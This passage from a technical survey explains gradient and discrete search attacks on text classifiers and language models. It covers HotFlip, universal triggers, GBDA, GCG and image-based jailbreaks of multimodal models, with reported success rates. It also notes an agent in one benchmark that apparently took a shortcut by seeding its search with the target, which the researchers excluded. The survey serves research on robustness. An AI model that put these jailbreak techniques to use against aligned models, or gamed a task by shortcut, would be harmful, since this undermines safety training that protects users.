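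Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly avoided the second problem by swapping characters instead of words, and only where the result was not a word the classifier knew. They treated an inserted or deleted character as a series of swaps, since every later character in the word shifts by one place. They combined several edits using beam search, keeping the ten best partly altered texts at each stage. They ranked these texts by adding up the estimates, recomputing the gradient after each edit.

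HotFlip attacked a classifier that sorts AG News stories into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto switched the label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. The attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. With swaps alone and no minimum confidence, it succeeded on 98.16% of stories. Adversarial training with HotFlip's own swaps reduced the success rate to 69.32%, while adversarial training with altered embeddings reduced it only to 87.43%. Training on small changes to embeddings therefore prepared the classifier less well for real edits, though the classifier trained on swaps was also tested on the kind of attack it had trained on.

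### One trigger for every review

HotFlip alters one text at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short sequence of words, called a trigger, that pushes a classifier towards the same label when placed in front of any text. The trigger minimises

average over texts t of loss(trigger followed by t, target label)

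which is the same kind of average that made Brown and colleagues' sticker work in almost any photograph. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with a placeholder such as "the the the".
2. Put it in front of a batch of reviews and average the gradients at each trigger position.
3. Use the first-order estimate to shortlist the most promising words for the first position, for example the best 20.
4. Put each of them into the trigger, run the classifier on the batch, and keep the few triggers with the lowest actual loss.
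5. Go on to the next position, and repeat the whole process with new batches.

The fourth step corrects for errors in the estimate, so the estimate only has to put a good word on the shortlist. Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates greatly improved the triggers. They also tried adapting projected gradient descent directly, by taking a small step in embedding space and then moving to the nearest word, but this converged more slowly.

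Their sentiment classifier labeled sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2). To rule out triggers such as "awful", they banned words from a list of sentiment terms. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%. The trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

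In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used nearly the same search to help models instead of fooling them. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to fill in missing words. They added trigger words and a blank to the end of a review and read the sentiment from the words the model predicted for the blank. They ranked candidates by e_b · g alone, because e_a · g is the same for every candidate. They then tested each of the top 10 or 100 with a forward pass, much as Wallace and colleagues had done.

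The best trigger for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, the model classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a phrase the researchers had written. For BERT, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. The search therefore produces odd-looking strings whatever its purpose. In 2020, *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* produced attack triggers that people found natural. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also tries to make triggers read better, because simple checks can detect ungrammatical ones.

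### What greedy search can guarantee

Changing several words at once creates an enormous number of possible combinations. A 100-word review has about 10⁴⁴ if each word has 15 possible replacements and up to 20 words can be changed. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that finding the best combination is NP-hard, even for some convex classifiers, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

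A greedy search makes the best single change, then the next best, and so on. It works well if each change helps less once others are in place. Let f(S) be the highest score for the target label that an attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. The function f is submodular if, for every set X contained in a larger set Y and every word w outside both,

f(X with w) − f(X) ≥ f(Y with w) − f(Y)

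Suppose the best m changes would raise the target's score by G. If f is submodular, some single change always closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap to G. After m greedy steps, at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain.

The guarantee applies only to the score, so greedy search can still fail to change the label. If the best five changes would raise the score by 3, greedy search is guaranteed to raise it by only about 1.9. If the label changes only after a rise of 2.5, the search may miss a successful attack.

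Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for two simplified networks. The first is a convolutional network, which processes the text in short windows. The proof requires that the windows don't overlap, that the last layer has no negative weights, and that no replacement lowers the output of any filter. It also leaves out softmax and dropout (randomly switching off units). The second is a recurrent network, which processes the words in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. Here the proof requires that the memory is a single number, that the weights on the memory and the output are positive, and that the activation function is concave and never decreases. The classifiers in their experiments did not meet these conditions. The recurrent one had 512 hidden units, and the convolutional one used dropout even during the attack. The theorem helps explain why greedy search succeeds, but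 its guarantee does not extend to the classifiers people use.

Their own search picks the five words with the largest gradients, tries combinations of replacements for them, keeps the combination with the highest actual score, and repeats. The table gives success rates against the convolutional classifier when each attack could change up to 20% of the words.

| Search | Fake news | Spam | Yelp reviews |
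|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate alone | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Greedy, one word at a time | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Gradient picks the words, real scores pick the replacements | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The estimate did poorly when its choices were not checked. Lei and colleagues attribute this partly to synonyms whose embeddings are too far apart for a local slope to be accurate. Dropout may partly explain the advantage over one-word greedy search, since its random noise can hide the effect of one word more easily than the effect of five.

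### Mixtures of words

Continuous relaxation lets an attacker keep using gradient descent by optimising the probability of each token instead of the token itself. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack called GBDA that uses this idea. GBDA stores a matrix Θ with one row per position in the text and one column per token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns each row into probabilities, and at each position the classifier receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. If a row gives "good" 60% and "dull" 40%, the average is (0.14, 0.18), which is not the embedding of any word.

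Optimising such averages directly could produce a mixture that fools the classifier even though no real text near it does. GBDA therefore adds random noise to the scores and sharpens the result, a technique called Gumbel-softmax. For one position, the weight of token j is

exp((Θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_v + g_v)/T)

where each g is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. This distribution has a convenient property: picking the token with the largest Θⱼ + gⱼ is the same as drawing a token at random according to its softmax probability. The formula is a smooth version of that draw, so it has a gradient. The temperature T controls how close it comes to a single token. If two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1, the first gets 73% of the weight when T is 1 and more than 99.99% when T is 0.1.

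The attack then minimises the average over such draws of

margin loss + λ₁ · (surprise to a language model) + λ₂ · (1 − similarity to the original)

The margin loss is the untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's. The second term favours fluent text. The third uses BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with the most similar token in the new text, using vectors that depend on context. After 100 optimisation steps, GBDA samples up to 100 texts from the final probabilities and stops when the classifier misclassifies one.

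With the whole vocabulary available, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 1.8% on longer film reviews. Guo and colleagues concluded that gradient search could close the gap between attacks on text and attacks on images. However, GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It also needs a lot of memory, since a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 require six million numbers. Tokens can also change when they are converted to text and back. One attack produced the tokens "jui" and "cy", which the software joined into "juicy" and then split into "juic" and "y". About 2% of tokens changed this way, with little effect on the attack's success.

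*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) separately relaxes the choice of which positions to change and the choice of which tokens to put there. A fill-in-the-blank language model supplies a list of likely tokens for each position, and the attack considers only those. At every step, TextGrad draws 20 complete texts from its current probabilities, averages their gradients, updates the probabilities and projects them back within the budget. Because the classifier always receives real tokens during the search, the attack cannot exploit a mixture of tokens.

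With up to 25% of the words or tokens changed, TextGrad made BERT misclassify 93.5% of SST-2 reviews, compared with 85.7% for GBDA and 56.1% for HotFlip. It took 3.7 seconds per review, a third of GBDA's time. Its success rate was 31.6% when it could change only 5% of the tokens. Hou and colleagues also ran a greedy search with the same lists of candidates, which succeeded on 87.8% of reviews. Gradient-based optimisation therefore raised the success rate by about six percentage points here, whereas many image attacks often fail without it and almost always succeed with it.

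TextGrad considers only replacement words that a language model predicts, which excludes most of the vocabulary but makes the attack faster and the text more fluent. These words fit the sentence but may differ in meaning from the original. For example, both "good" and "dull" fit before "movie".

The original figures for GBDA on AG News imply a success rate of about 96% against BERT, but later tests found lower rates. Hou and colleagues measured 70.3%, and Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured 42.1% in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. On SST-2, the two later groups got similar results, 85.7% and 83.4%. Settings such as the weight on similarity could explain much of the difference, but any one of these numbers alone would be misleading. From 2023 onwards, researchers also tried GBDA on problems with known solutions, which it often failed to find.

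### When a swap changes the right answer

A small change to an image rarely alters what it shows, but swapping a single word can reverse the meaning of a review. Ebrahimi and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied HotFlip to whole words. They allowed a swap only if the two words' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the words were the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under these restrictions, one or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Some of these errors were not very worrying. In one scathing review, the attack replaced "good" with "terrific", and the classifier treated the sarcasm as sincere praise.

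Morris and colleagues later found that TextFooler also lost most of its success under stricter checks, so the high success rates of word-level attacks depend heavily on loose checks.

Penalizing changes in meaning doesn't reliably prevent them either. One example in Guo and colleagues' paper comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits. The second says that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum, and the classifier correctly labeled the pair a contradiction. After GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", the classifier labeled the pair an implication. This counts as a successful attack, but a careful reader might well choose the same label. The word "no" is one token among many, so replacing it lowers an average similarity score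 only slightly.

How people judge altered texts depends on what researchers ask them. To test HotFlip's character edits, people labelled 600 news stories, half of them altered. Their median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered stories. Lei and colleagues had five people label 60 texts. The majority answer was as accurate on altered spam and reviews as on the originals, but on fake news its accuracy fell from 70% to 50%. With so few texts, that drop probably represents about two articles.

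Guo and colleagues instead asked people to pick the altered text from a pair within ten seconds. People chose correctly 76% of the time for GBDA and 78% for an earlier attack, BAE, where guessing would give 50%. So a text can keep its label and still look altered. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that the TextGrad paper itself reports that 56.5% of its attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. A success rate of 93.5% would be much lower if it counted only texts that kept their meaning.

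### Edits to single characters

Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that attackers should go back to characters, because a reader can usually see through a typo. They measure the change by edit distance, the smallest number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters that turns one text into the other. Their attack, Charmer, works without gradients:

1. Test every position, including the gaps between characters, by putting a space there and measuring the loss.
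2. At the 20 most sensitive positions, try every available character as well as deletion.
3. Keep the version with the highest loss, and repeat until the label changes or the limit on edits runs out.

The table compares attacks on BERT. The similarity score, which has a maximum of 1, comes from a separate network that compares the meaning of whole sentences.

| Attack | SST-2: success | Edits | Similarity | AG News: success | Edits |
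|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 100% | 1.5 | 0.90 | 98.5% | 3.7 |
| TextFooler | 95.2% | 17.2 | 0.82 | 79.0% | 53.2 |
| TextGrad | 94.0% | 21.6 | 0.75 | 85.9% | 55.4 |
| GBDA | 83.4% | 12.2 | 0.85 | 42.1% | 17.8 |

Edit distance favours character attacks, since replacing one word can take several edits. But Charmer also had the highest similarity of these four on SST-2 and the highest success rates on both tasks. A faster version fooled Llama 2-Chat, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 95.5% of SST-2 reviews. Another version of Charmer, based on projected gradient ascent, did worse.

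Characters are easier to exploit partly because an edit that a reader barely notices can greatly change the model's internal representation of the text, roughly as small pixel changes do in an image attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that when they changed "local" to "loral", the words with the closest internal vectors in their character-based classifier included "moral" and "coral" but not "local". In a token-based model, a typo often splits a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

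Character edits can still change the meaning, people notice typos, and a spelling checker may correct them. Against one published defence, which groups similar spellings together, only 0.96% of Charmer's attacks succeeded when they had to follow five rules, such as leaving the first and last letters of each word unchanged. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped the rule that allowed only lower-case English letters, 98.1% succeeded.

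Adversarial training against character edits didn't protect against word substitutions, or vice versa. Training with Charmer cut the success rate of single-character edits from 64.0% to 20.3% but left the rate for TextFooler, which substitutes words, at 95.2%. Training with TextGrad cut TextFooler's success rate to 71.4% but did not reduce the rate for character edits, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 92.4% to 80.9%.

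### Any wrong label or a chosen one

HotFlip, GBDA, TextGrad and Charmer all count any wrong label as a success. Lei and colleagues define their attack as targeted, but each of their three tasks has only two labels, so the target is the only wrong label. The sentiment triggers also have only two labels to choose from. These results can't show how much harder it is to reach a particular label than to reach any wrong one.

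Seq2Sick (2018) attacked translation and summarisation systems, which have a wider range of possible outputs. It used projected gradients to alter the input until chosen keywords appeared in the output. It reported high success rates with fewer than three words changed, but concluded that these systems were harder to attack than image classifiers.

Wallace and colleagues ran a targeted test with three labels on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference. They added a single word before the second sentence of each pair. Among pairs where the first sentence implied the second, the word "nobody", which their search found, made one classifier label 99.43% as contradictions. Some of those answers may be defensible, since a reader could take "nobody" as a clumsy negation. But the word was also the strongest statistical sign of a contradiction in the training data, and words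 chosen only for that association also worked as triggers. The classifiers had learned to use the association as a shortcut.

Attacks in the opposite direction mostly failed. For pairs that contradicted each other, the five best triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the classifier, and triggers rarely made a classifier label any pair an implication. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on words shared by the two sentences to assign that label. A fixed trigger can't supply those words, because they differ from pair to pair.

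## Images and text compared in the same model, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, researchers used models that read both images and text to attack the same language model through pixels and through words. Pixels gave the attacker far more control, partly because the methods of searching for adversarial text at the time missed inputs that would have worked. Those methods have since improved a great deal, though more on some models than on others.

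The models in these comparisons put an image encoder in front of a language model. The encoder turns a picture into a short list of vectors, which the language model processes alongside any text embeddings. Every step is differentiable, so an attacker can backpropagate from the output to the pixels. The attacker can seek a particular output from the same language model either by running projected gradient descent on the picture or by searching for text tokens.

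### Tests with a guaranteed solution

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first tested two recent text-only attacks on Vicuna, a language model tuned for chat. Even with 30 tokens, neither attack made the model produce the chosen words more than 8% of the time. Either no such text could make the model produce those words, or the attacks failed to find text that would.

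Researchers who test image defences face the same ambiguity. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) resolved it by testing each attack on a modified classifier known to have adversarial examples. For each test picture, they made random altered versions, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its edge. They then replaced the classifier's last layer with one trained to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer did so perfectly, every version at the edge was an adversarial example, and an attack that found none was too weak. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack in the original paper failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

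With text there is no need to plant anything, because a computer can try short sequences until one works. Carlini and colleagues built their tests on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack".
2. Put every possible sequence of N tokens in front of it, or a million random sequences if there are too many, and record what GPT-2 produces next each time.
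3. Keep the text if the result is almost always the same but occasionally different. After "Barack" it is nearly always "Obama", but with "The first name [" in front, GPT-2 would probably produce a closing bracket.
4. Make the rarest result the target.
5. Give the attack the text and the target, but not the sequence that worked, and let it look for any N tokens that produce the target.

The second step has already found a sequence of the right length that produces the target on the same model. If the attack fails in the fifth step, it must be because the search missed such a sequence, not because the model is robust or the attack has too few tokens.

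The researchers chose targets that appear about once in a million tries, and set N to 2, 5, 10 or 20. The two attacks were GBDA, which optimises probabilities over tokens, and ARCA, from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023). ARCA updates one token at a time and scores the whole vocabulary at once with averaged first-order estimates. The researchers also let both attacks use more tokens than the known solution needed.

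| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

GBDA had done far better against news classifiers, where any of three wrong labels counted as a success. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the attack had to make it produce one that almost never appears in that position. The Wikipedia text also separated the attacker's tokens from the output. Carlini and colleagues point out that both attacks largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for, and that controlling the output from a distance is harder.

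Brute force is impractical because, at one success in a million tries, finding one solution takes about a million runs of the model. The researchers tested only GPT-2 because this takes so much computation. The results show that the two searches missed solutions, but they don't show that those solutions were easy to find. Carlini and colleagues expected the same attacks to do worse on larger chat models.

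### Gradient descent on pixels

The same researchers then attacked three models that take images as input: Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. They started from an image of random noise and ran projected gradient descent for at most 500 steps to make the model begin its answer with a chosen phrase. The attack worked every time on every model, including a version of Mini GPT-4 with extra training on human preferences.

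The changes were small even though the attack did not effectively limit their size. The average L2 change ranged from 0.86 on LLaVA to 3.91 on LLaMA Adapter. A change of 0.86, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, would alter each value by just over half a level on a 0 to 255 scale.

The difference between this 100% and ARCA's 11.1% can't be attributed to images and text alone, because the two experiments used different models and different targets. The text attacks also had a fixed number of tokens, while the image attack could change the picture by any amount. Carlini and colleagues concluded from the image attacks that some input vectors make these models produce almost any chosen output, and from the GPT-2 tests that text searches miss solutions that exist. They conjectured that a better search might give an attacker similar control through text.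 The image results alone can't establish this, because the vectors that come from a picture may be unlike the embedding of any token.

### One image against 32 tokens

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, made a closer comparison of image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4. The model converts a picture into 32 vectors, so they gave the text attack 32 tokens to fill the same space. They optimized both attacks to make the model more likely to produce the same 66 sentences, running each for 5,000 iterations with eight sentences at a time. The image attack used projected gradient descent. The text attack used the search from *AutoPrompt*, which shortlists tokens by gradient and then tests them, and it could choose any tokens.

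The text attack needed about 12 times as much computation, because a discrete search has to run the model on many candidate tokens. It still ended with a higher loss than the image attack, even when the image attack could change each pixel value by only 16/255.

The difference was less clear in the model's other output. The 66 sentences were offensive, so Qi and colleagues also tested whether the attacks made its writing more toxic in general. They gave the model 1,225 openings from a standard benchmark and used an automatic classifier to flag toxic continuations.

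| Input added to each opening | Continuations flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 34.8% |
| Attacked picture, budget 16/255 | 53.6% |
| 32 attack tokens | 54.8% |
| Attacked picture, budget 32/255 | 59.4% |
| Attacked picture, budget 64/255 | 67.2% |

On this measure, the text attack did about as well as the image attack with the tightest budget, and slightly better by a second classifier's scores. When people judged the model's responses to 40 requests in four categories, the text attack beat that image attack in one category, came close in another and fell well behind in the other two. Neither attack directly optimised for these measures, so the loss is better evidence of how well each search worked, and the image attacks did clearly better on it.

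Qi and colleagues cautioned that no theory guarantees that images are easier to attack, and that better discrete search might narrow the gap. The image and text attacks in their comparison used the same number of positions, but an image can take vastly more different values than 32 tokens can.

### Stronger token search

A better search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appeared within weeks, in July 2023. It uses the first-order estimate to shortlist swaps at every position in the text, tries many of them on the model and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. *AutoPrompt* had considered one position at a time.

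In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measured how far a few added tokens can steer a language model's next word. They put up to ten tokens in front of passages from Wikipedia and checked whether a chosen token became the model's most likely continuation. They used the best search methods available that autumn to find the added tokens, and tested three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. The search could produce the token that really came next in the passage at least 97% of the time, and any of the 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. In some cases, adding four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely continuations into the most likely one.

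These rates are far higher than ARCA's, but most of the targets were much easier. A token among the 75 most likely already has a fair chance of appearing, while the GPT-2 tests used targets that turned up once in a million tries. Bhargava and colleagues also had no guarantee that each target had a solution, so when their search failed, a better one might have succeeded, or there might have been no solution to find. They proved that some outputs are unreachable for a single self-attention head, the component of these models that passes information between tokens, by deriving a condition that every reachable output must meet.

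Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, repeated the comparison between images and text, using GCG to search for the text attacks. They attacked a version of LLaVA with 13 billion parameters, which converts a picture into 32 tokens, so the text attack again had 32 tokens. In the first of three tasks, a single picture or string of tokens had to make the model answer every question with the same sentence. The researchers built the attacks with 52,000 ordinary instructions and tested them on 1,000 new ones.

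| Attack | Exact sentence produced |
|---|---|
| Image, budget 2/255 | 0% |
| Image, budget 4/255 | 94% |
| Image, budget 8/255 | 99% |
| Image, budget 32/255 | 100% |
| 32 tokens found by GCG | 13.5% |

Most of the model's answers to the text attack contained the sentence, but the success rate was only 13.5% because answers that went on with a few extra tokens counted as failures. In the second task, the model had to copy the user's question into a fixed template. Images with budgets of 8/255 or more succeeded 73% to 96% of the time, and the text attack never succeeded. The third task had a looser standard, with people judging whether the model had made a reasonable attempt at requests it would normally decline. Text reached 82%, compared with 90% to 92% for images with those same budgets. In these three tasks, text did worst where the output had to be exact.

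The image attacks failed completely on the first two tasks when pixel changes were limited to 2/255 or less, and they depended on white-box access. An image built for two models produced the target sentence 99.8% and 80.6% of the time on those models, but never on a third.

In 2025, Rando and colleagues described discrete optimisation against language models as extremely inefficient and close to random search. They wrote that the strongest attacks on image classifiers had come from white-box optimisation, while the best attacks on language models often came from human experts.

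### Forcing random tokens

*Claudini* (2026) compared 33 published search methods on making a model produce ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, a target with no harmful content and no meaning to exploit. The model's input is 15 tokens chosen by the attacker, plus the usual formatting. Each method gets 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The score is the loss for the target sequence, which would be zero if the model were certain to produce it.

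The researchers then gave AI agents the code and results of the published methods and let them write and test new ones. For comparison, they also automatically searched for better settings for 25 of the published methods. The table gives the losses on targets not used during development. The first column of numbers is the average over five models, and the other columns show three of those models individually.

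| Method | Average | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 11.01 | 11.17 | 12.15 | 7.08 |
| Best method without gradients | 10.51 | 10.76 | 8.66 | 9.97 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | 11.67 | 7.55 | 6.47 |
| ARCA | 7.11 | 12.26 | 9.51 | 1.28 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 7.62 | 4.15 | 1.78 |
| Best published method on average | 3.23 | 4.05 | 3.41 | 2.15 |
| Best tuned method on average | 2.51 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 1.86 |
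| Agent-designed method | 1.85 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.41 |

If these losses are averages per target token, as their size suggests, GBDA's 11.01 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 60,000 per target token. GCG's 4.43 corresponds to about 1 in 84, and the agent-designed method's 1.85 to about 1 in 6.

ARCA beat GBDA here on average, as it had in the GPT-2 tests, and GCG beat both. GCG also did far better than any gradient-free method given the same amount of computation, so for this task at least, the gradient is a much better guide than "close to random search" implies. Two newer continuous relaxation methods averaged 4.44 and 4.47, about the same as GCG, so GBDA's poor result was not typical of that approach.

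Much of the weakness of text attacks in 2023 therefore came from that year's search methods, although this benchmark has no images and can't be used to measure how much of the gap between images and text remains. Just tuning the settings of published methods lowered the best average from 3.23 to 2.51. The agents mostly combined published ideas and tuned the result, which lowered it to 1.85.

Like the GPT-2 tests, the task also has a known solution, because 15 tokens leave room for the ten target tokens and a short instruction to repeat them. One agent, running on GPT-5.5, noticed within eight attempts that it could start its search with the target already in the input, which gave a loss of 0.04 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers left this version out of the main comparison because they wanted better search methods rather than a shortcut for one task.

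The agents' methods did not have the lowest loss on every model. A published relaxation method had the lowest loss on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.27. On Llama-2-7B, a tuned version of GCG had the lowest loss, at 3.05, which was still much higher than the loss of an input that a person could simply write down.

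## Why text is harder: the causes separated, 2023 to 2026

Weak search methods explain part of the gap that researchers measured between attacks on images and text in 2023. Three properties of text help explain why the search is hard. Replacing a token changes the input too much for a gradient to predict the effect well, an optimised vector rarely lies near a useful token, and there are far fewer possible short texts than possible images. The first two make a suitable text hard to find even when one exists, while the third limits what any text of a given length can do. Discrete tokens inside a model give little protection if the attacker can still adjust pixels.

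### Steps too large for the gradient

Step size matters even in a model with a single input. Suppose the input is a number e, the loss is (e − 2)², and the attacker starts at e = 0, where the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. The only available tokens are at 1, 2 and 5. HotFlip's first-order estimate of the change in loss is the gradient multiplied by the length of the move.

| Move from 0 | Predicted change in loss | True change |
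|---|---|---|
| 0.03, a pixel-sized step | −0.12 | −0.1191 |
| To the token at 1 | −4 | −3 |
| To the token at 2 | −8 | −4 |
| To the token at 5 | −20 | +5 |

The estimate's error here is the square of the step, so it is 0.0009 for the pixel-sized step of 0.03 and 25 for the jump to the token at 5. The estimate ranks that token first, although it is the only one that raises the loss. An image attacker who moves 0.03 (about 8/255) at a time can recompute the gradient after every step and will stop close to 2 after some 67 steps. A text attacker can get a new gradient only after the input has moved to another token.

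*ADAPT* measured how well the estimate works in Gemma 2 2B on 50 features. The researchers took prompts saved from earlier GCG runs. For each prompt, they tried 64 swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient scores and recorded which ones raised the feature's activation. Useful swaps were almost equally common at every rank in this list, but the largest improvements clustered at the best ranks.

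The gradient still has some use. The 1,024 candidates are the top 0.4% of a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the result concerns only the order within a short list. When the researchers drew swaps at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from swaps with better gradient ranks. They also tried swaps to which the model assigned high probability in that position. Many of the useful ones again had good gradient scores, but others had some of the worst. These were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, whose value the gradient estimate seems to systematically understate.

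The gradient is therefore useful for finding a promising part of the vocabulary but is little help in ranking the tokens within it, so the better searches use it only to shortlist tokens.

Large steps also make a search depend more on chance. In a second experiment, *ADAPT* ran GCG three times from the same starting prompt on 50 features, most of them difficult. The median gap between the best and worst final activations was 0.20 times the highest activation found in a dataset. Starting from a prompt written by the model gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. On images, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues got very similar losses wherever they started. The text and image experiments had different goals, but an attacker's problem is much easier when any starting point leads to a similarly good result.

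### No token near the best vector

An attacker can avoid large steps by optimising the input vectors directly and converting them to tokens at the end. This works for pixels because rounding moves each colour value separately, by at most half a level. But choosing a token sets all the numbers in its embedding at once, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only 50,000 combinations of those numbers.

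These combinations are extremely sparse. Suppose the embeddings lie inside a ball of radius R in d dimensions. A ball with half the radius has 1/2ᵈ of the volume, so having a token within R/2 of every point in the larger ball would take at least 2ᵈ tokens, or about 10¹⁵⁴ for 512 dimensions. The loss also doesn't steer the optimiser towards the tokens that do exist, because it depends only on the model's output.

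Even the nearest token may be a poor choice. Suppose the loss near the best vector is 100x² + y², where x and y are the distances from it in two directions. A token at x = 0.5 and y = 0 is much nearer than one at x = 0 and y = 2, but its loss is 25, while the farther token's loss is 4.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had this problem with a single vector in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*. They optimised it to raise the probability of words such as "Wait" at the end of each reasoning step, so that the model would keep reasoning instead of answering. When they put the vector in front of 50 maths problems, a model with eight billion parameters reached its limit of 4,000 tokens on every problem, compared with 2% without the vector. When they replaced the vector with the nearest token, the loss typically returned to its level before the optimisation.

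To find out why, Zhang and colleagues optimised two vectors from different random starts and measured the loss along the straight line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so each vector could tolerate small changes. After rounding, the loss was high along the whole line, including at the ends. They concluded that rounding to the nearest token changed a vector by more than it could tolerate.

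They then added random noise during the optimisation to make the vector more tolerant of rounding. The optimisation still converged when the noise was ten times as large as the typical spread of values in the model's embedding matrix, but the rounded vector still failed. A likely reason is that random changes mostly cancel out, whereas moving from the optimised vector to a token undoes the particular changes the attack depends on. Rounding every 300 steps and then continuing didn't help either. The loss jumped each time, and the jumps did not get smaller. Other measures of distance gave no better results.

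This experiment does not completely isolate rounding, because there may be no single token that keeps the model reasoning, in which case every rounding method would fail. GBDA also has to turn a continuous result into tokens, and its failures in the GPT-2 tests can't be explained this way, because every target there had a known solution. But two newer relaxation methods did about as well as GCG in *Claudini*'s comparison. Rounding is therefore a serious obstacle for simple methods, but attackers can partly work around it.

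### How many inputs an attacker can choose from

Bits give a common measure for pictures and text. If an attacker can choose among 2ᵇ different inputs, the choice is worth b bits.

| What the attacker can choose | Bits |
|---|---|
| Any colour image of 224 by 224 pixels | 1,204,224 |
| Changes to that image of up to 8/255 | about 615,000 |
| Changes to that image of up to 1/255 | about 239,000 |
| One vector of 512 numbers, 16 bits each | 8,192 |
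| 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 500 |

The second figure comes from the image's 150,528 colour values, each of which can take 17 levels within a budget of 8/255. Each value therefore contributes about 4.1 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 17. The true figure is slightly lower because values close to black or white have fewer levels available. A text would need about 39,000 tokens to offer as much choice.

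The number of possible attack texts also limits how many outputs an attacker can produce. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, an attacker who chooses n tokens from a vocabulary of size V can produce at most Vⁿ different outputs. There are Vᵗ possible targets of t tokens, so with a vocabulary of 50,000, at least 49,999 out of every 50,000 targets are unreachable if the target is even one token longer than the attacker's text.

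How much this matters depends on the target. Picking one of 1,000 image classes takes about 10 bits, picking one of four news topics takes two bits, and forcing ten exact tokens takes about 156 bits. An image attacker has far more choice than any of these tasks requires. A text attacker has plenty for a news topic but a much smaller margin for a long, exact output. This may be one reason text attacks did well against classifiers and badly when researchers demanded an exact sentence.

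### Fort's scaling law

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) tested whether an attacker's control grows in proportion to how much of the input they can change. The idea is that if the attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has, most inputs will lie close to regions that produce each possible output. Image classifiers always have this imbalance between input and output. With a language model, a researcher can vary the size of both by changing more or fewer input vectors and demanding longer or shorter outputs.

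The attack adds a vector to each of the first few embeddings in a text and uses 300 steps of gradient descent to make the model continue with a chosen sequence. Both the text and the target are random tokens, so the model cannot guess what comes next. Fort recorded the target length at which half of the attacks succeeded and found that it followed a simple rule:

longest target = κ · f · a / n

Here a is the number of tokens whose vectors the attacker changes, f is the fraction of the numbers in each vector that the attacker may change, and n is the number of texts, each with its own target, that the same change must work on. The multiplier κ is the number of output tokens that one input vector can determine. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, 12 combinations of a, f and n lay close to the same line. This is evidence about the effect of the amount of control alone, because a smaller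 f gives the attacker fewer numbers to choose but leaves each number continuous.

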